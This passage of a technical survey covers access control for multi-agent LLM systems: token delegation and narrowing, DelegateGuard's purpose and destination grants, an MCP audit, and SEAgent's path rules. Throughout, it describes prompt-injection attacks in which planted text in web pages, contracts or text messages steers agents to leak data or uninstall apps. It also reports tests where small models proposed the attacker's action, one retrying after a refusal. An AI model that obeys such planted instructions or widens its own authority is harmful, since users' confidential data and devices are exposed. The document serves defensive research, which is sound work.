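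That figure is only a rough guide to the overhead of replication. The tests replicated only the database, so replicating the rest of the Provider would add more overhead. They also compared two different database products, which may account for some of the gap. The delay for a single task is easier to accept. Scheduling a meeting took about 8.9 seconds of model and network time with GPT-5.4-mini, to which the original Provider added 0.32 seconds and the replicated one 2.45 seconds. Full replication may therefore suit a small company with a few sensitive agents, but not a public registry with millions.

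With monitoring, the system kept about 95% of its throughput. The server operator compares the Provider's incoming requests and outgoing answers with the changes in its database. If Dan removes a rule and the Provider confirms it, but no matching change appears within a set time, the monitor reports an attack. In the tests, the monitor waited 100 milliseconds for each change and detected every attack after a short delay. Monitoring requires records that the attacker can't alter, and it shifts some of the trust from the Provider to the server operator.

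Auditing needs no access to the servers and kept about 85% of throughput, with audits making up a quarter of the traffic. Owners send requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, an auditor registers two agents whose policies forbid contact and checks that the Provider refuses it. Suppose the Provider misbehaves on a share $\alpha$ of requests, a check detects misbehaviour with probability $q$, and the auditor makes $m$ checks every $\delta$ seconds. The expected time to detection is then

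$$\frac{\delta}{1-(1-\alpha q)^m}.$$

In the experiment, the auditor repeated its four checks every 15 seconds, and three of them could detect the attacks. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $q = 1$, the expected time to detection is about 23 seconds.

The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else, and the simulated attacks hit all owners and agents indiscriminately. A real attacker might want only to let Mallory's agent reach Bob's. The Provider could then answer every other request correctly and pass every audit without recognising the auditors. Monitoring suits this case better because it checks every request, including Mallory's.

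Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid, which uses full replication for the part of the registry that holds the most sensitive agents and monitoring for the rest. When one part out of ten was replicated, the average delay was 0.63 seconds, about twice that of the original system. A company could use the replicated part for agents that make payments or read personnel records.

Monitoring and auditing detect an attack only after it has begun, so Bob's bank details could be stolen before anyone repairs the Provider. None of the remedies stops a compromised Provider from copying private data. Full replication may make copying easier, since it stores the registry on more machines.

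## Delegation tokens: authority that can only shrink along the chain

SAGA's tokens specify which agent may send requests but not for what task, so an admitted agent can ask for anything. A delegation token also limits what its holder may do. If the office's record system accepted only delegation tokens, the writer's token could let it read the price list for the comparison but not the salary records.

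### What a bearer token gives away

Many websites already use a standard called OAuth to share limited access through tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, maintains OAuth. The charter of its OAuth group, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), gives the example of a user who wants a printing site to print private pictures from a photo-sharing site. The printing site gets a token for that purpose, and the user never hands over a password.

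An OAuth token is usually a bearer token, so whoever presents it gets the access without further proof. Suppose the planner holds a bearer token with all the employee's access to prices, sales figures and email. If it passes the token unchanged to the writer, the writer can do everything the planner can, although it only needs to look up some figures and draft a page. A thief who copies the token from the writer gets the same access. The record system can't tell them apart because they all present the same token.

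*AI Identity* (2026) traces this practice to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to consent and that one program calls one service. Agents often act long after the person has left, and they call several services in a chain. Developers who use OAuth unmodified therefore let the agent replay the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key. The person's absence is probably the smaller problem, since *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. The chain is harder because the original design has no step for passing on part of a token's authority.

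### Exchanging one token for another

The IETF added such a step in the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones and colleagues, 2020), which lets a program trade the token it received for one suited to its next call. The program sends an authorization server a subject token, which identifies the person the request is for, and optionally an actor token, which identifies the program that will act. The server validates what it receives, applies its own policy and issues a new token.

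With only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The record system sees the employee and has no sign that an agent is involved. With both, the server can issue a token that names the employee and the agent separately. If the planner gives the writer a task and the writer then needs the price list, the token could contain:

```
{
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "scope": "prices:read",
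  "act": {
    "sub": "writer",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the `act` field nested inside it names the previous actor. The specialists in Microsoft's EAIR experiment had no such record of who was making a request.

A service must decide on the basis of the employee, the scope and the current actor. The standard calls the earlier actors in the record "informational only", so if a request had passed through the web reader, the record system could log that fact but could not refuse the request because of it.

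The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It leaves that to the server's policy, and a careless request can produce a token that is broader than the task needs. If a program asks for a set of scopes $S$ at a set of services $T$, it is asking for every combination,

$$S \times T.$$

Suppose a writer needs to read the price list and write to the document store. If it asked for read and write access to both, it would also get permission to change the prices.

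### Binding a token to its holder, and narrowing it

Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it. Two later OAuth standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, fix this by tying the token to a cryptographic key. The token contains a fingerprint of the holder's public key, and the holder must prove that it has the matching private key. With mutual TLS, the holder proves this when it opens the connection, and with DPoP, it signs a short proof for each request. SAGA's tokens, which contain the agent's public key, use the same idea.

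Binding stops others from using the token but doesn't reduce what it permits. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer. They rely on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The issuer starts with a secret key $K$ and the token's identifier, and each caveat $c_i$ then uses the previous code as its key:

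$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}_{\sigma_{i-1}}(c_i).$$

A token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code. The holder can add a caveat using that code, but can't remove the caveat $c_i$ without the earlier code $\sigma_{i-1}$, which it never received. The service that knows $K$ recomputes the whole sequence and rejects the token if the codes don't match. Biscuit, a newer format, achieves the same with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret used to create it.

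Macaroons and Biscuit prevent a holder from widening a token, but they don't force anyone to narrow it. A careless writer agent could still pass on its own token without adding a caveat. If the token were bound to the writer's key, the next agent couldn't use it, and the writer would have to request a new token for that agent. The code handling that request can check what the writer is trying to pass on.

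### Three handoffs in the office

Suppose the employee wants the comparison to cover the company's best-selling products, so the planner needs access to sales figures as well as prices. The planner delegates the drafting to the writer, which asks the database agent for the prices.

| Holder | Token requested by | Permitted actions | Expires | Handoffs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Employee | Read prices, read sales, draft page, email client | 15:00 | 2 |
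| Writer | Planner | Read prices, read sales, draft page | 14:30 | 1 |
| Database agent | Writer | Read prices | 14:10 | 0 |

If $S_i$ is the set of permitted actions at step $i$, $t_i$ the expiry time and $d_i$ the number of handoffs left, the code that issues the tokens checks that

$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i, \qquad t_{i+1} \le t_i, \qquad d_{i+1} < d_i.$$

Now suppose the competitor's page contains a planted request for staff salaries, and the web reader's summary carries it to the writer. The writer asks for a database token that includes the salary records. The code compares the two sets and finds that

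$$\{\text{read prices}, \text{read salaries}\} \not\subseteq \{\text{read prices}, \text{read sales}, \text{draft page}\}.$$

It refuses, and the database agent never receives the task. It would also refuse a token that lasted until 16:00, or any attempt by the database agent to pass the work to a fourth agent, since the database agent has no handoffs left.

The allow-list in the office table lets the writer hand any task to the database agent at any time, while the token permits that handoff only for prices and only until 14:10. But this protection depends on how much access the first row grants. If the employee had given the planner access to salaries, the writer might have inherited it, and the same request would then have passed.

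### Who writes the first grant

South and colleagues concentrate on that first row and propose three tokens. The user's ID token already exists in ordinary logins and comes from an OpenID Provider, a service that confirms who somebody is. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The new part is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two.

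The user logs in, registers the agent with the provider and issues the delegation token. A service that receives it can verify all three tokens and see which person the agent acts for. The delegation token should also include conditions such as an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. Because the user signs the delegation token, this design satisfies the rule from Lampson and his co-authors that only A can appoint B to speak for A. In token exchange, the authorization server makes that appointment, and the employee has to trust the server's policy.

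One of their examples shows why the agent-ID token is useful. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that nobody notices. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have sent the video to a person for review.

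The permissions themselves are harder to write. South and colleagues distinguish tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from resources, such as a folder or a database. They recommend basing enforcement on resources, because a company can list its folders but hardly every way of drafting a report. In their proposal, a language model translates the user's sentence into formal rules, and the user checks the rules before they take effect. They don't consider natural language reliable enough on its own, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places.

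That check is the weak point. The researchers warn of prompt fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. A user who approves a bad translation has signed a valid token with the wrong permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe the same division in later systems, where a model may choose the scope and cryptography only prevents anyone from expanding it afterwards.

### DelegateGuard: a purpose and a destination

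The tokens in the office table limit actions, but "email client" had to be written as an action of its own to keep the mailer from writing to strangers. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, make the destination a separate part of the grant and add a purpose. Each grant is a tuple

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle,$$

where $h$ is the holder, $p$ the purpose, $L$ the kinds of data it may carry, $O$ the permitted operations, $S$ the permitted destinations, $d$ the remaining depth and $r$ a mark that shows whether somebody has revoked the grant.

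In DelegateGuard's main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a worker. The orchestrator may read, transform, send and delegate, with the user and internal systems as its permitted destinations. The worker has a narrower purpose and may only transform and send, with the user as its only permitted destination. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the address is not among the worker's permitted destinations. If the orchestrator tried to create a worker with permission to send there, DelegateGuard would block the handoff before the worker's model had read anything.

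Code outside the models, a reference monitor in Lampson's sense, checks each proposed action $a$ against the holder's grant. It permits the action when

$$p_a \preceq p, \quad o_a \in O, \quad L_a \subseteq L, \quad s_a \in S,$$

the right agent is asking, and nobody has revoked any grant in the chain. The symbol $\preceq$ means that one purpose falls under another, as formatting a summary falls under summarising.

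Restricting the purpose adds less protection than restricting the destination, because the monitor compares two labels without checking whether sending a paragraph really serves formatting. In the researchers' tests, agents that gamed the purpose label gained nothing because the limits on data and destinations still applied.

The evaluation covers five office workflows: email, calendar scheduling, contracts, code review and customer records. The researchers attacked each workflow through three channels with three kinds of request: an outside destination, a wider grant, or an action under a revoked grant. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues rightly call this a check that the code matches its specification, because any correct implementation would block these attacks. The same holds for their run over 517,401 emails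 from the energy company Enron, in which the monitor checked only labels, not the text.

When real models took the worker's place, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. Both models are small and date from 2024, so stronger models might comply less often, but the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model. In a longer test, Qwen could try again after a refusal. In one email case, it proposed the forbidden transmission a second time, and the monitor refused again.

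The researchers also ran complete workflows with scripted agents under five kinds of control. Each rate in the table comes from 45 runs.

| Control | Attacked runs with a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks secret content | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

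DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of destinations at stopping leaks. It did better in ten further cases, blocking actions that the list allowed. In five of them, an agent continued after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five, it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The researchers built these cases around things a list of destinations cannot express, so the score of ten out of ten was predictable. A company whose agents always stop when their tasks end, and whose destinations each receive only one kind of data, would gain little from using DelegateGuard instead of the list.

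They also tested what happens when the first grant is wrong. In DelegateGuard, trusted code called an adapter writes that grant from a template. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through, even though the monitor worked as designed. Some other errors made the grant too strict. For example, when it omitted permission to send, the monitor blocked all the legitimate actions. As with the office's lists, people would complain only about the missing permission.

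### Eight requirements and four products

*Delegation Without Trust*, an August 2026 audit by Dantuluri and Sundi, examines how much of this developers get without building it themselves. The authors' company sells a product with such controls, so they have an interest in finding gaps. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output and derive eight requirements for limiting the damage. The table lists these requirements with the audit's rating of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic for connecting agents to tools and data.

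| Requirement | MCP's authorization rules |
|---|---|
| Every handoff can be traced to a person's grant | Partly |
| Each handoff can only narrow authority | No |
| Tokens work only for their holder | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys are replaced automatically | Partly |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No |
| Code outside the model makes the decisions | Partly |

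The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default, though none is presented as an authorization system. MCP does better because it builds on OAuth. It requires each token to name the server it is for, so a token for the calendar server won't work at the payroll server. But it has no rule for narrowing authority between agents.

The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Dantuluri and Sundi relied on reading code and specifications, except for the LangGraph test, which used a script in place of the model. Another table in the same paper rates MCP differently on three of the eight: it lists key replacement and revocation as missing and logging as partly covered. Both tables show that MCP lacks narrowing, the rating that matters most for delegation chains.

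The servers companies deploy may be less secure than the specification. The audit cites a separate study of 7,973 public MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication. All 119 servers with OAuth tested in that study had at least one flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handoff, binds it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the usual bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

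Both figures depend on the simulation's setup. The authors chose the number of actions in the environment, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they delegated. With ten times as many actions in the environment, the contrast would have been ten times as great. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the general point that the damage depends on the size of the task when there is a broker and on everything the token can reach when there isn't. That point is sound. A company that already restricts its agents' accounts would start from far fewer actions than the simulation did.

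The broker also withstood eleven attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In one test, as expected, an attacker who could present the victim's identity as well as its token got in, so binding protects a token only as well as the company protects the key behind it. The tests used no live model, the broker has not been connected to any of the frameworks, and its code is not public.

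### Misuse within the granted scope

According to the audit, the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, which the paper defines as an attacker manipulating an authorized agent into a use that nobody intended. A token can't block these attacks in general, because it only determines what the agent is authorized to do. The broker can block a manipulated agent only when the agent tries to use something outside its grant.

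In the office, suppose the planted text contains an instruction for the writer to include last quarter's sales figures in the comparison. The writer is allowed to read sales figures, because it needs them to pick the products, and it is allowed to draft the page. The planner is allowed to have the finished page sent to the client. The client therefore receives confidential figures even though every token passes every check.

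Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any check that ignores content. Let the monitor's decision depend only on the holder, the purpose, the operation, the kind of data, the destination and the chain of grants:

$$\text{decision} = f(h, p, o, L, s, \text{chain}).$$

If the monitor permits a harmless message to some destination, it must also permit a message that has the same six properties but contains a secret, because $f$ returns the same answer for both. Anyone who can read that destination can then read the secret.

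All the leaks that remained in their tests were of this kind. In the code review workflow, the agent's permitted destination was a public comment that the attacker could read. The leaks disappeared when the researchers treated every destination as internal, but 36 of 84 attacks succeeded when they added three more workflows with public destinations. The prototype also relied on agents to declare what kind of data they were sending, so a hijacked agent could drop the label. The design for a finished system has the software that connects to each data source attach the labels, and agents could not remove them.

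The filter in the earlier comparison did stop these leaks, because it read the content. It also blocked four of the five legitimate actions it was tested on, since a summary of a confidential contract contains confidential text. The researchers recommend combining the two and checking content only when it is going somewhere outsiders can see. The filter would then check the office's email to the client but not the contract summary.

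Narrow tokens would still have stopped several of the attacks described earlier. In Costello's attack on ServiceNow, a token that covered only the ticket the administrator had asked about would not have given access to the second ticket. Unit 42's financial assistant could not have bought shares with a token for collecting news. Both protections depend on limiting the token to what the task requires. A token that gave the ServiceNow agents all the administrator's roles would not have prevented the attack, even if it had been properly signed, bound and recorded.

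### Cancelling a task that is already running

If the employee cancels the comparison at 14:05, the writer may still be drafting and the database agent may have a query queued. Zhou and Zhang list this among the basic difficulties of agent access control, because a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan.

Token exchange by itself offers little help with revocation. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. Revoking the planner's token therefore doesn't affect the writer's unless a server adds that behaviour. Otherwise, the office would have to wait for the tokens to expire, and the database agent could continue for five minutes and the writer for 25.

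Shorter lifetimes reduce this gap. In one of the standard's examples, the new token is valid for one minute. But a writer with a half-hour task would then need about thirty tokens, and the server that issues them would have to be reachable throughout. Unlike revocation, expiry doesn't require anyone to act. If the planner crashes, it can't revoke its sub-agents' tokens, but they still expire.

DelegateGuard instead revokes every grant derived from a revoked grant, and its monitor checks the whole chain before each action. An agent in a work queue that becomes active after the user has cancelled the task therefore cannot act, which accounts for five of the ten cases in which DelegateGuard did better than the fixed list. The prototype has no expiry times, though the researchers say others can add them. Without them, a worker whose supervisor crashed would keep its authority until a person or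 another program revoked it. Revocation also takes effect immediately only if every action goes through one monitor. A service that verified a Biscuit token by itself would have to check a list of revoked tokens to detect the cancellation.

Agents that serve several tasks complicate this. If the database agent is working for two employees and one of them cancels, it should keep its access for the other. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a design that treats grants as arrows in a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path of valid grants leads to it. The office could get a similar result by giving the database agent a separate token for each task, but the agent would have to use the right token for each query, and Hardy's compiler failed at that kind of choice.

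Revocation also can't reverse what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang mention results that stay in an agent's memory after it has lost access to the source. They also describe messages that might be sent twice on a retry, because the confirmation failed and delivery is uncertain. If the writer had read the sales figures by 14:05, cancelling its token would stop further queries but would not remove the figures from its draft.

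### Work at the IETF and NIST

The OAuth family already includes token exchange and DPoP, but it lacks an agreed way to combine them across a chain of agents. The IETF's approved charter for its OAuth group, last updated in June 2026, includes a work item called "Complex Delegation". It covers automated agents that act for users, including across several organisations.

Several drafts address the record of earlier actors, which token exchange treats only as information. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways of preserving and checking the chain, which differ in how much of it each party can see. Such checks are needed because a server that validates the subject and actor tokens only separately could accept two from different tasks and sign a record of a handoff that never happened. *OAuth Actor Profile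 for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for the record. Both are individual proposals, which anyone may submit to the IETF.

Another proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has got further in the standards process. It describes how agents can use existing standards for identity and access, and deliberately defines no new protocol. WIMSE, the IETF's group on identity for software workloads, has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name, according to its status page from September 2026. This means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

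A separate IETF session in July considered whether to form a group for protocols between agents. Its organisers left authorization to the OAuth group and agent identity to WIMSE, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* and the session's slides.

In the United States, NIST is at an earlier stage. It released its concept paper on agent identity on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April (NIST, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper favours adapting OAuth and similar standards over inventing new ones, and the proposed project would look at ways to trace an agent's actions back to the person who delegated the authority. NIST received more than 600 formal responses. One of the paper's authors is due to present them, along with NIST's next steps, in a talk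 on 10 November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

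## SEAgent: rules over paths instead of pairs

A delegation token limits what an agent may do, but it stays valid after the agent has read a planted instruction. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, which accounts for what the agent has read. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to which others. It checks each tool call against the graph and blocks any that would complete a forbidden path.

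This is a form of mandatory access control, which means that the rules apply whatever the individual agents decide. Ji and colleagues want the rules to stop privilege escalation, which they define as any action that the user's request didn't need. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of actions that fulfils the request $q$, an action $\tau$ is an escalation when

$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

It is usually impossible to list $T_q$ in advance, so SEAgent's rules approximate it based on where information came from and what the tool at the end of the path can do.

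### Labels and the graph

The graph starts with one arrow, from the user to the agent that receives the request. SEAgent adds an arrow whenever an agent messages another agent, calls a tool, receives a tool's result or retrieves text from a document database.

Before the system runs, somebody labels the agents, databases and tools. An agent or database is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", depending on whether anyone has verified it, and a database also has a privacy label. Users have no labels, but SEAgent keeps a separate graph and memory for each user. Each tool has five labels. The table lists their possible values and the ones that would fit two tools on a phone.

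| Label | Possible values | Read a text message | Uninstall an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External | Local |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Write |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | High | Moderate |
| Privacy of the output | General, personal | Personal | General |
| Integrity of the output | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |

Rules about labels can cover tools that didn't exist when the rules were written. If the office's payment agent brings a tool labelled "high sensitivity", the existing rules apply to it at once, whereas a list of forbidden pairs would need new entries first.

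### A text message about Slack

In the paper's example, an SMS agent handles text messages and a settings agent manages the phone's configuration. The user asks the SMS agent to read a new message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack, a chat app. The SMS agent passes the instruction on, and the settings agent tries to call the uninstall tool.

A rule about pairs would have to open or close the handoff from the SMS agent to the settings agent for every task. But the user might also tell the SMS agent to get rid of Slack, and then the same handoff would be fine. The graphs differ:

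```
At the start
  user -> SMS agent

After the message prompts the handoff
  user -> SMS agent -> read_SMS
  read_SMS -> SMS agent -> settings agent -> Uninstall_App    blocked

If the user asks for the removal instead
  user -> SMS agent -> settings agent -> Uninstall_App        allowed
```

Ji and colleagues leave the message-reading tool out of their description, but SEAgent records every tool call, so the tool belongs in the graph. They also don't name the rule that blocks the call. Of the four rules they wrote for their tests, the one against instructions from outside sources fits best. With more descriptive names, it amounts to:

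```
Goal  deny
Path  tool:$source -> * -> tool:$target
Rule  source.integrity == "UNFILTERED"
      AND source.object == "EXTERNAL"
      AND (target.sensitivity == "MODERATE"
           OR target.sensitivity == "HIGH")
      AND (target.action == "WRITE"
           OR target.action == "EXECUTE")
```

The asterisk stands for whatever lies between the two tools. The path from the text message to the uninstall tool satisfies every condition. When the user asks for the removal, no outside source precedes the call, so the rule doesn't match. The paper doesn't work through this second case, but SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

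In both cases the settings agent receives the task, because SEAgent intervenes only when an agent tries to use a tool.

SEAgent therefore has the same default as a list of forbidden pairs, but each entry can cover far more. Forbidding the web reader to delegate directly to the mailer closed only one of the office's 16 routes, while one path rule could close them all if the asterisk matched any number of agents. Ji and colleagues intend the asterisk to cover indirect paths, but their published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. If the algorithm is read literally, the pattern above would match a path with one agent in the middle but miss the Slack path, which has two. The software may handle this differently, so anyone who adopts it should test it on longer chains.

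If several rules match, the most specific one applies. A rule can also prompt the user, who may refuse, allow the call once or always allow the pattern. "Always" creates a permanent exception for the path, so a user who chooses it because of a sensible request in a friend's text would probably also let in requests from strangers, whose messages follow the same path.

### Access that depends on what came before

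Rules that depend on history are much older than language models. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised one for analysts at financial firms. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential files may open a bank's files, but not those of a competing oil company. The analyst is free to start with either oil company, but can't then open the other's files.

Let $y(o)$ be the company that a file $o$ concerns and $x(o)$ the group of competitors that the company belongs to. An analyst may open file $r$ only if every file $c$ they have already opened satisfies

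$$x(c) \neq x(r) \quad \text{or} \quad y(c) = y(r).$$

A fixed table of permissions cannot express a rule that depends on what has already happened. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who needs one analyst to take over the files of a sick colleague. Whether this is acceptable depends on which files the analyst has already opened, which a list of permitted files doesn't record. SEAgent has a similar rule that lets the settings agent uninstall apps only until an outside message has reached it.

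Secrets can leak even when analysts read only the files they are permitted to read. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's file, the second can read them there. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash also forbid analysts from writing to one company's file while they can read another company's confidential data.

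This prevents the leak but makes ordinary work difficult. Kessler (1992) points out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that a person can get write access to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's version relaxes the rule and adds more walls as information moves.

A related problem is that SEAgent can lose track of where a shared file's contents came from. It clears its graph and the agents' context after each request so that a web search in one request can't make a harmless request for a photo in the next look like an attack. A language model then selects the earlier messages and results that a new request needs, and SEAgent restores the arrows from their sources. But if the web reader saves a competitor's page in a company folder and the writer opens it during a later request, the new graph starts with the tool that reads the folder. Under the paper's criteria that tool is local, so the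 rule about external sources would not apply, even if somebody had labelled the folder's contents as unfiltered.

### Whether a right can ever reach someone

SEAgent's graph records what has happened during a task, but an administrator may also want to know beforehand what could happen. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warn that simple protection operations can interact in very complex ways, which informal arguments often miss. The take-grant model from the 1970s uses a graph to determine whether a given party can ever obtain a given right.

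*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) represents rights as arrows in a graph and describes four operations that change the graph. A party with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. A party with a "grant" right over another can give the other any right it holds itself. Parties can also create new objects and remove their own rights.

Suppose the web reader has only a grant right over the mailer, and the mailer has the right to send email outside the company. Snyder illustrates the model with a sequence that, applied to the office, runs as follows:

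1. The web reader creates a folder that it can take rights from and grant rights to.
2. It gives the mailer the right to grant rights to the folder.
3. The mailer puts its own right to send email into the folder.
4. The web reader takes that right from the folder.

The original arrow pointed from the web reader to the mailer, but the right travelled in the opposite direction. In a system where every party can act, a party can obtain a right if somebody holds it and an unbroken chain of take and grant arrows connects the two, whichever way the arrows point. Papers such as *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that a computer can test this in time proportional to the size of the graph. For more general sets of operations, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a party can obtain a right.

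The test assumes that everyone cooperates. In the office, the mailer must give away its right in the third step, which a careful mailer would refuse to do. Snyder therefore also calculates the smallest number of parties that must act, which is two here. He treats theft separately, as the case where the right's owner never grants it to anyone. The owner may still be deceived into taking part in other steps, much like a confused deputy.

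Someone can also receive information without ever getting the right to read its source. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives an example in which Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox that Baker can read. Baker never gets permission to open the file but can read the copy. Abel, who can take Baker's rights, can then read the copy too, although Charlie may have meant it only for Baker.

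Bishop and Snyder also give a fast test for such transfers. Information cannot pass directly between two passive objects, such as files, without an active party to copy it. Before deployment, the office could use a test of this kind to check whether salary data could ever reach the web reader. Because the test counts every possible transfer, it would flag many that never occur in practice. SEAgent reacts only to transfers in the current task, but it can't warn anyone beforehand.

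### Attacks blocked

Ji and colleagues consider five kinds of privilege escalation: hostile requests from users, instructions planted in tool results, instructions planted in document databases, untrusted agents, and trusted agents misled by untrusted ones. They ran large tests only on the planted instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against SEAgent, an undefended agent, and IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each tool in a separate compartment under a central hub. Where the benchmark has several categories, the share is given as a range.

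| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 50–80% | 43–55% at the hub, 3–6% in a compartment | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

On InjecAgent, SEAgent's rules were triggered about as often as the undefended agent obeyed the attacks. SEAgent therefore stopped the calls the models attempted, without making the models harder to fool. The zeros also depend on the rules matching the attacks well. InjecAgent's data thefts all end with an email, and one of the four rules blocks personal data from reaching an email tool.

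The evidence on attacks between agents is a single case. A user installs a web browser agent from an outside source, and hidden instructions lead it to ask a smart lock agent to open the front door. The browser agent is labelled "unfiltered" and the unlocking tool "high sensitivity". SEAgent blocks the call because a rule forbids paths from unfiltered agents to tools above low sensitivity. To protect against hostile users, Ji and colleagues rely on the separation between users, and they ran no further tests.

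### Ordinary tasks and cost

To test whether SEAgent interferes with normal use, the researchers used API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. They rewrote each task as a single request and left SEAgent's memory off.

| Tools needed | Correct calls, no defence | Correct calls, IsolateGPT | Correct calls, SEAgent | False alarms, IsolateGPT | False alarms, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
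| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent took about as long per task as the undefended agent, while IsolateGPT took two to five times as long as SEAgent. But in the original version of the tasks, with its memory switched on, SEAgent took 5.8 seconds on tasks with one tool, compared with 1.8 for the undefended agent. SEAgent scored 68.3% overall and the undefended agent 73.0%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. The gap was much larger on tasks with two tools, where SEAgent scored 50.0% and the undefended agent 74.4%.

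They also tested teams of nine agents planning travel and five arranging mortgages. SEAgent met slightly more of the goals in travel and clearly more in mortgages (63.1% against 52.5%), while using 32% fewer tokens in travel and 39% fewer in mortgages. It used fewer tokens because its memory kept less of the conversation. These tests didn't measure the effect of the rules, because the simulated tools lacked the detail needed to label them and the researchers therefore enforced no policy. Checking for matching rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average. How often path rules would wrongly stop a team of agents remains unknown.

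### Getting the labels right

Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label InjecAgent's 80 tools. They measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when the labels match perfectly. Kappa was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model gave a tool for opening web pages low sensitivity, while people chose moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. A mistake like this matters because three of the four rules don't apply to a target with low sensitivity.

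A single label can determine whether a rule applies to a tool. A phone stores its text messages locally, so somebody could reasonably label the text message tool "local", and the rule that protected Slack would then no longer match.

A tool's label also covers everything that comes through it. A message from the user's sister and one from a stranger both count as unfiltered, and SEAgent can't change the label while it runs. Fixed labels make its decisions predictable and easy to audit, which Ji and colleagues see as an advantage for safety-critical systems.

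### Useful work that the rules stop

SEAgent raised two false alarms on API-Bank. In both, the agent searched Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment, and the rule against outside instructions blocked it. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, although their own labelling instructions class information from public channels as unfiltered. The trusted label would remove the false alarms but also let through anything an attacker wrote into an article.

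The office would have the same problem with its price comparison. The competitor's page is an external, unfiltered source, and the labelling instructions give sending email as an example of moderate sensitivity. If the rule covers long paths, it blocks the email the employee asked for. The graph shows that the page could have influenced the email, but not whether the influence was a price or an instruction.

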